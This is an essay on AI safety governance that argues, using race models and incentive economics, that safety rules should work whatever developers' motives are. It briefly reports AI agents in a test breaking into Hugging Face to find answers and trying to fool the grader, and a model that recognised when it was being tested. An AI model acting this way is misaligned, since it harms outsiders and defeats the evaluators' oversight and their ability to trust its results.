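# AI Safety Rules for Developers with Different Motives: Commitments, Audits, Liability and Law

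## Why safety institutions should not depend on developers' motives

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are only a few, most of them American or Chinese. Several of their leaders say openly that the models could do great harm, for instance if they help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, or if people lose control of them. Governments, researchers and the developers have proposed many ways to reduce the danger, including public promises, special company charters, outside auditors, insurance and laws. Economists would call these institutions, meaning standing rules that shape what people do.

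Some safety institutions depend more than others on the goodwill of the companies they govern. A promise that a company can withdraw is only about as reliable as the company's wish to keep it. A fine works even on a company with no such wish, provided somebody detects the breach and collects the money. The central argument is therefore that safety institutions should work whatever the developer's motives are. People can accept this without thinking developers are greedy or dishonest, if they agree that nobody can count on every company to be well-intentioned and honest for as long as the danger lasts.

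### The developers and what moves them

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Their competitors include Google DeepMind, Meta, Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary grew out of his start-up xAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its market value reached $2 trillion that day.

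AI developers have roughly four kinds of motive. Commercial motives concern revenue, investors and market share. Altruistic motives aim to make other people's lives better or safer. Geopolitical motives concern which country leads, and personal ones include pride, ambition and wealth. A company or a person can have all four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging the industry to slow its gains in capability, Amodei writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and of AI that might cure most major diseases within a decade. He also writes that holding back could leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic set out to "succeed commercially". At the price of the share sale, he and his six co-founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over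 $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, so even the personal gain is mixed with other motives.

Governments also press developers not to slow down. After Amodei's essay came out, President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). A developer that slows down therefore risks losing standing in Washington as well as customers.

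### Incentives and information

Five terms from economics make the argument easier to state exactly.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on people outside the company. For example, Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and most of the people exposed to those risks will never own a share. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from sufficiently powerful AI but would never face a claim for damages if their AI wiped out humanity. The participant called this "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one expert's reasoning, not a finding of the survey, but it fairly explains why profit alone could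 lead a firm to spend too little on safety.

Market incentives still produce some investment in safety, though too little. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it fails, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fee. Competition among those businesses generally raises this investment. Audits backed by fines raise it further, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. That result assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator has. Customers also have no market incentive to pay to prevent harm that falls only on other people.

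Hidden information means facts that a developer knows and the regulator does not. A developer's own tests might show that a new model is very good at breaking into networks, months before anyone outside can try it. Hidden action means conduct that the regulator cannot observe directly, such as whether engineers investigated a worrying test result or reran the test until the model passed. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay on AI that helps to build its successors, concluded that "we predominantly rely on faith in the frontier labs" for this to go well.

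The developer may not know some of the important facts either. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes safety tests in which Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of safety, because the model may behave differently when it is not being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

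A rule is incentive-compatible when honesty or compliance is each party's best choice given its own aims. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it among self-interested people with private information. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents and not to companies, but its formula fits both:

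$$u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a)$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is what party $i$ gains from action $a$ without the institution, $S_i(a)$ is the penalty the institution attaches to that action, and $u_i^I(a)$ is the gain minus the penalty. The designer must choose penalties that make the safe action the one with the highest $u_i^I(a)$. If skipping a safety test saves a developer $10 million and the chance of detection is one in five, a developer that cares only about money will run the test only if the fine exceeds $50 million.

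When joining a scheme is optional, it must leave developers no worse off than staying out, a condition called the participation constraint. The Dispatch described a California bill, SB 813, that offered protection from liability to developers that met the standards of a private body licensed by the state's Attorney General. A profit-seeking developer would join only if that protection was worth more to it than the cost of meeting the standards. A law that binds every developer does not need to offer such an incentive, although a company may still lobby against it or move elsewhere.

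### The argument step by step

Motives are hard to observe. In July 2026 a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google and OpenAI added their names within days, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its closed models from competition. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. We can't infer Anthropic's motive from its refusal, because a company afraid of misuse and a company afraid of cheap rivals would both have refused. The signers' motives are just as hard to determine. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it may also sincerely believe that openness is good for the world.

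Developers may not know their own motives either. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". She doubted that someone inside one would ask the right questions about public benefit. If she is right, a regulator would need to know more than what executives think, even if it could find that out.

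Motives also change as owners and staff change, and a regulator writing rules in 2026 cannot know who will run AI companies in 2036 or what those people will want. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but in 2025 it became a for-profit company and separated itself from those roots, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a prominent voice for AI governance, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026. Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to pause development under certain conditions, and it now has public shareholders, although its founders keep a majority of the votes. Google printed the motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus. By 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission was charging it with deceiving users about their privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times'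 *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. These events do not prove that anyone's ideals decayed.

Differences between companies also matter because the harm from one company's carelessness can fall on the public. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five frontier developers and that each has a 90% chance of being careful enough, independently of the rest. The chance that all five are careful enough is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If any one of them can cause a catastrophe, the public's safety depends on the least careful, and the good character of the other four does not help much. Competition may make the odds worse by pushing careful companies to take risks as well.

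An incident in July 2026 showed, on a small scale, how AI development can harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws. The AI agents in the test began communicating through a shared software repository and together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. They then tried to fool the automated grader. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to treat carelessness as one firm's trait.

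An institution that depends on good motives therefore works on developers that would have taken most of the care anyway, and fails on those that would not, the developers for which people wanted an institution. Rodriguez reaches the same conclusion from competition, arguing that someone has to set rules for all the companies at once because every week of delay gives rivals an advantage. Amodei makes a similar case for regulation, writing that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The magazine itself argues that such rules would entrench Anthropic and other large firms. That is a serious objection to particular rules, but it is not a reason to rely on goodwill instead.

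### Sincerity under pressure

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on the internal workings of AI models, has said that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works inside incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He was speaking at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, at the presentation of the Pope's encyclical on AI. He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed that many people at the laboratories sincerely meant to do right, but said that however sincere they were, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

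Olah proposed that religious communities, scholars, governments and civil society, who are outside the incentives, pay close attention to the laboratories and tell them when they are failing. This remedy is weaker than his diagnosis seems to require. Critics can embarrass a company, but they need access to see hidden information and legal power to make anyone stop. If incentives sway even sincere people, they probably also affect how those people respond to criticism.

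In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, "even if we grant the good intentions of its leaders". He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to have them and can fine banks that misbehave. Voluntary monitors lack this backing, and Karpf expects the industry to capture them.

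Parts of Karpf's essay are less convincing. He infers that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" because Anthropic was not delaying its share sale. Three days earlier, Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, had reported that OpenAI's chief executive was putting his company's listing on hold and giving safety as the reason. By Karpf's test, Altman should seem more sincere than Amodei, yet Karpf credits only Amodei with sincerity. Companies delay listings for many reasons, so the timing is poor evidence of motives. Karpf also writes that Amodei wants the industry trusted to regulate itself, although Amodei's essay calls on governments to require outside evaluators at the other frontier companies. Karpf answers that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic, which may be true. But Karpf's main point does not depend on a judgement of Amodei,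 and is stronger without one. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, puts that point more simply in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, arguing that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones judging its risks.

### What motives still do

There is a good case for relying on developers' motives. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer holds it back "when something looks wrong". It is hard to see how a statute could define that last phrase. Much of this conduct is also invisible from outside. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre training a new AI model looks the same as one answering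 questions about recipes. Where nobody can specify or check the right behaviour, the only safeguard left is that the people doing the work want to get it right.

Amodei adds that good practice spreads. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This evidence deserves somewhat less weight because it is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence and includes no figures.

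A developer's choices are stronger evidence of its motives when they could lose it money. Early in 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, and the US government moved to designate it a "supply-chain risk". Fortune (2026) said this could have devastating consequences for Anthropic's investors. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding how good Astra was at hacking. Rodriguez calls that pause expensive and admirable. A reputation for care can attract staff and customers, so neither episode rules out a commercial motive. Still, a company concerned only with the next quarter's results would probably have acted differently in both cases, and it would be odd to design rules as though developers' motives did not differ.

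Amodei does not treat good motives as a substitute for law. The same November essay proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside checkers with access much like an employee's, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Rules have to work even when developers lack goodwill, though goodwill is still needed for whatever the rules cannot cover. The two conflict when a rule weakens goodwill. For example, people who used to take care for its own sake may start doing only what the rule requires, an effect economists call crowding out.

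Any proposed mechanism, from a public promise to a criminal statute, should therefore be tested on whether it works on a developer that cares only about profit and whether it preserves the goodwill of one that cares about more than profit. A promise that a company can revise at will may easily pass the second test but do nothing to restrain a company that never meant to keep it. A long list of compulsory checks could restrain the profit-seeker but fail the second test, if it taught conscientious engineers that safety was the compliance department's job.

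## How competition can make well-meaning developers take risks

A well-meaning developer can still take risks it would rather avoid. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic analysis of AI competition, opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both companies released more capable models later that year.

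Competition is the best-studied explanation for why well-meaning developers take risks. Honest mistakes and investors' preferences may also contribute, and neither requires anyone to be greedy or reckless.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, so more safety lowers the score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

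Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the rest get $1 - e$, where $e$ is "enmity", the loss a team feels when somebody else wins. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Whatever the level of enmity, no team wants a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $d$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below $s - d$. Overtaking is then worth about $s - d$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

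$$s(1-e) \ge s-d, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{d}{e}$$

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{e}\right)$$

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows. The leader also wins every time, so the danger comes from the leader rather than from a reckless outsider who overtakes it. The leader gives up precautions because the team behind would otherwise be willing to cut its own.

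This result assumes that safety slows a team down, that the team with the higher score always wins, and that the teams cannot make a binding agreement. If a given amount of safety lowered a team's score by only half as much, the leader's safety at an enmity of 1 would double to 0.4.

### When altruism works like enmity

In the model, a team's reason for minding a loss doesn't matter. One company may want the market for itself, while another believes that its rival's AI would keep a dictator in power. If both think a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, both have high enmity ($e$) and will give up safety to win. An altruistic developer that is convinced its rivals are dangerous can therefore behave just like a ruthless one. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as one reason against stopping or pausing. This kind of belief raises $e$.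 The fear may be well founded, though, and it need not lead to recklessness, since Amodei also wants the industry to slow down.

Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose a follower has no enmity but believes that the leader is only half as careful as it appears. Letting the leader win is then worth $s/2$ to the follower, the same as if its enmity were 0.5. In the example above, the leader's safety would fall from 1 to 0.4.

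Altruism can also make a race safer. Because the payoffs run from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a team's own success, enmity is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. A developer that cares about everyone a disaster would kill counts the disaster as a larger loss, which lowers its enmity. If it thinks a disaster would be a hundred times worse than a rival's success, its enmity is 0.01 and even a tiny lead is enough for full safety. But if it thinks a rival's success would be half as bad as a disaster, its enmity is 0.5. A developer's beliefs about its competitors, which may be wrong, therefore matter more than whether it is altruistic.

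### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when there are more teams or when the teams know more about each other. The chances of disaster below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and $\mu$ set to 2. A $\mu$ of 2 means that capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
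|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams always increase the danger in the first and last of these cases. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a $\mu$ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

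In the paper's model, the race is always safest when developers don't know how capable each of them is, a result the paper calls surprising. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions, whereas one that knows nothing has no particular rival to fear. This result depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the difference, so it isn't a general argument against transparency. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races between states in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. There, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, because states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder.

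The 2013 model also has only one round, so developers can't react to what a rival does, and such reactions change the value of information a good deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to keep up, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Its model seems more realistic for companies that release a model every few months and watch each other closely.

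### What newer race models change

Economists returned to the subject in 2025 and 2026 with models that run over time and treat developers as profit-seeking firms. These models show how much danger, and how much restraint, can arise among firms that neither hate their rivals nor act from altruism.

The newer work mostly confirms that more competitors mean more risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects building the AI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part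 and hope to win. This would explain how an executive could sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as possible.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put a size on the pressure. In this model each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Delay reduces the total hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, because safety research has more time to catch up. Delay also costs money and gives rivals a better chance of winning the market. A competing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

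$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and $\kappa$ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. If one rule bound all the laboratories and maximised their joint profit, the hurdle would be $r$, because no laboratory could gain on another. With three laboratories, $r$ of 0.25%, $\kappa$ of 0.075 and $\pi$ of one half, the competing laboratory's hurdle is about 8.3%, or 33 times the hurdle under the joint rule.

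The laboratories in this example take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, and the figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose $\kappa$ so that competing laboratories would use half of their computing power for research. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduced it to about 4%.

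An altruistic laboratory might respond by slowing down alone. In Gan's main example, if one laboratory cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. But Gan found that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with everything else they stand to lose.

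#### How dangerous the technology has to be

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether firms will stop racing to save themselves once the danger is great enough. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between those limits. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

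The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, these are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each would earn more by racing whatever the other did. Above 1, they can sustain pacing but not constant racing, because even a firm whose rival always raced would gain by slowing for a while. Between the cutoffs, either pacing or constant racing can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. This resembles what game theorists call an assurance game. The middle band has width $(1-g)\beta$, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

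The low-hazard range may be the most worrying for the public. Firms in this range race because the danger to their own profits is small compared with the gains, but the danger to the public may not be small. Fudenberg and Koh note that the range in which firms always race would shrink if they counted some of society's losses as their own. Good motives can therefore reduce racing in this model, provided that firms are moved by concern about the disaster and not by fear of the rival.

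*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, making a catastrophe more damaging widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy an AI that is bad for society, instead of deterring the race. Smaller disasters do not stop them either, because the winner still takes everything. Fudenberg and Koh's result probably differs because their firms earn profits continuously rather than competing for a single prize, and can respond to each other's moves, so a firm that speeds up has something to lose. The pessimistic result also assumes two identical players and a pace of safety learning that neither can change. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful model fits better if AI leadership remains temporary, as it has been so far.

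#### Fear of a rival that will never stop

*Racing to Ruin* describes two firms that would both like to stop racing, which would end the danger, but each suspects that the other may be a "crazy" type that will race whatever happens. When trust is low enough, two rational firms race until disaster is certain. At moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. At high trust, endless racing becomes unlikely.

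In one of the paper's illustrative settings, a firm takes an average of two units of time to learn that its rival has stopped. Racing is then the only outcome if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Above about 17%, the firms are in the high-trust range. Real developers face less clear choices, and these numbers assume a disaster that is very likely and would harm both firms. Still, the results suggest that mild distrust alone would not force rational firms into a fatal race. Getting news about rivals faster does not always help, because each firm may then prefer to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

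#### Races with human players

All of these models assume that the players calculate well, which experiments with people can partly check. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the rules of a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe always gives a higher payoff in the round itself, but each use raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

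*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the Unsafe option more often, and that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general willingness to take risks did not by itself explain these choices. This supports the idea that people's position in a race changes how careful they are. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because in Domingos and Han's game a company's risk falls only on that company, and players have no real laboratory or country at stake.

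### Honest mistakes by well-meaning actors

Good intentions can lead to harm even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people or organisations that care only about the common good, each able to take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the actor that goes ahead tends to be the one that has most underestimated the harm.

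Publishing the weights of a powerful model is a step of this kind, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose that publication would in fact be dangerous, and that each of five well-meaning developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

If five developers each independently make the right decision nine times out of ten, at least one of them will be wrong 41% of the time. With ten developers, this rises to 65%. The arithmetic is the same as for five developers who are each 90% likely to be careful, but here all of them are careful and well-meaning.

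This number depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would make the same mistake together, and the chance would be only 10%. Real developers share many methods and employ people with similar training, so their errors probably overlap, and the true figure would lie between the two.

Under the proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity", actors would give weight to the group's judgement before going ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg themselves concede that history does not clearly support the principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse is not a flaw in all agents. A developer that knows about the problem can allow for it, for example by asking why four others with similar evidence have held back. This is good advice,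 but a company in a race has a reason not to take it, because consulting others takes time. A requirement to compare test results before any irreversible release would help even if every developer had good motives.

### Which developers stay at the frontier

Competition may also affect which motives prevail among developers, by determining which companies survive. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and many chips, and most developers get much of both from investors and cloud-computing companies that want a return. If a developer seemed likely to shelve a finished model to protect other people, beyond what the law or its reputation required, these backers would prefer to fund a rival. Over time, companies that put profit first, or behaved as though they did, would get the money and chips, and the others would drop out, even if no developer's motives changed.

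Backers have leverage over developers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, a major investor that also supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and he returned as chief executive within days. But the strong version of the selection argument holds only if caution costs money, backers can recognise caution in advance, and they have a better alternative. Caution does not always cost money, since customers will pay more for a safer model, and investors joined Anthropic's share sale despite its stand on military use. A company with scarce talent and loyal customers evidently has some freedom to be cautious.

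These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. Backers may tolerate a developer giving up some profit, but probably not so much that it falls far behind. They would tolerate the least when it matters most, which is when a developer has a very valuable model and is unsure whether it is safe. There are too few frontier developers, and too few years of evidence, to say how much profit backers would let a developer give up.

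### The race to the top

Amodei responds that competition can also spread good behaviour. In his "Race to the Top", recruits can reward a practice by choosing Anthropic and telling other companies why, and customers and the press can reward it in much the same way. Other developers can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk can improve society's oversight. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works indirectly. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it.

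In terms of the 2013 model, the strategy reduces how much of its score a team loses by being careful, provided that caution attracts good engineers and paying customers. A leader can then take more precautions with the same lead. A considerable strength of the strategy is that it should also work on a purely commercial rival, even one that doesn't admire Anthropic, as long as it wants the same recruits.

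The main objection to the Race to the Top is that it speeds up the race it is meant to make safer. A company that wants others to copy it must build models good enough to be worth copying, and its rivals will try to match the models as well as the precautions. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a note that it still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Critics can reasonably use that note against him, since a company that can set an example from second place has less need to push for first. They can also doubt that the precautions are good enough. If the best available precautions are inadequate, the public would still be in danger even if every company adopted them.

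Gan's model gives some idea of how these effects might balance. When safety research becomes 25% more productive for everyone, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to the same speed. Because safer models make speed less risky, however, the laboratories raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains, but the calculation leaves out the extra speed that comes from having another strong competitor at the frontier, which is what critics worry about. Measuring that would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody knows.

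Companies seem most likely to copy each other's practices when those practices barely slow them down, such as a new test or a published report. Slowing down is harder to spread this way, because a company that slows alone gives up the lead that made others want to copy it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support soon after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, but doing so did not require any of them to slow down first.

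## Designing rules for a mixture of motives

Competition can push a well-meaning developer into behaving much like a greedy one, so it may seem safest to write every rule for the greedy one. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed a similar maxim for designing governments, that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. On this view, a good constitution makes that interest serve the public, while a bad one leaves people with only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no security at all.

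Hume found it strange that the maxim of treating everyone as a knave could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". His explanation was that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains individuals, but members of a group can count on their own side's approval for whatever helps it, and they soon learn to despise what opponents say. Groups also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the whole group acts as though nobody cared about the public. The point about approval fits AI companies well, since an engineer who would never endanger strangers for money may work among colleagues who all admire a risky release. The point about majorities fits less well, because a few founders can often overrule everyone else, for better or worse.

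James Madison, in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788), gave similar advice about the proposed US Constitution. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have both the means and the "personal motives" to resist the other branches. He argued that if men were angels, they would need neither these devices nor any government. His design works without anyone having to find out which officials have good motives. An outside tester whose career advances by finding dangerous flaws in a developer's model would be a similar check.

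### When a developer complies

A little algebra shows how penalties and goodwill fit together. Let $g$ be what a developer gains by breaking a safety rule, including any lead over its rivals. The regulator detects the breach with probability $p$ and then collects a penalty $F$, so the expected penalty is $pF$. Let $m$ be the value that the developer places on complying for its own sake, or in other words the most it would give up to keep the rule if nobody were checking. Breaking the rule is then worth $g - pF - m$ to the developer, and it complies when this is zero or less:

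$$pF + m \ge g$$

Suppose that three developers could each gain $500 million by breaking the same rule, and that the regulator catches one breach in four.

| Developer | $m$ ($ million) | Expected penalty needed ($ million) | Fine needed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 520 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Third | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |

The first developer needs no penalty. But the regulator cannot observe $m$, and every developer wants to appear to have a high $m$. A single penalty that works on all three must therefore be large enough for the third. If the regulator instead designed the rule for the average developer, with an $m$ of 240, it would set the expected penalty at 260, and two of the three would break the rule.

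Competition makes compliance harder to secure by raising $g$. If a close race increased the gain from 500 to 600, even the first developer would need an expected penalty of 80. Its values would be the same, but it would give up more by acting on them.

### Penalties that weaken goodwill

This calculation assumes that introducing a penalty leaves $m$ unchanged. The economist Samuel Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, calls this assumption separability. He reviewed 41 experiments and found that it commonly fails. Incentives strengthened people's ethical motives in a few cases but more often weakened them. Bowles repeats the economist Bruno Frey's warning that "a constitution for knaves may produce knaves". An incentive can lead people to see selfishness as appropriate, make them more selfish over time, or take away their feeling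 of acting freely. It can also show that whoever imposed it distrusts them or hopes to profit from them.

In the example, suppose that an expected penalty of 10 lowers the first developer's $m$ from 520 to 450. Its reasons to comply now add up to 460, which is less than the 500 it would gain from a breach, so it breaks a rule that it kept when there was no penalty. The regulator must raise the expected penalty to 50 to make it comply again.

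An expected penalty of 500 would avoid this problem, since the first developer would comply even if its goodwill vanished. Julian Le Grand, a scholar of British social policy, considers this reply in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?* (1997). He calls altruists knights and self-interested people knaves, and imagines a hospital where most doctors are knights but a few spend their working days on the golf course. Performance-related pay should get the golfers to work. It may also lead a devoted doctor to wonder whether she has been undervaluing her work, a risk that Le Grand takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. If the incentives are right, this might not matter to the hospital, because doctors who become knaves will work as hard for money as they once did for patients. Le Grand answers that there is something distasteful about turning knights into knaves, and that the scheme must leave doctors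 no way to look good on paper while neglecting patients.

The second answer matters more for AI, because regulators cannot see much of what developers do. When nobody outside can check a developer's conduct, $p$ is zero and the condition becomes $m \ge g$. Suppose that skipping an unrecorded safety check would save the first developer 480. It runs the check if its $m$ is 520 but not if its $m$ is 450, however large the fines for breaches that inspectors can find. Heavy penalties can therefore secure the safety measures that inspectors can check and still lose some of those they can't. The size of this loss depends on how much goodwill the penalties destroy.

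### What fines did at day-care centres

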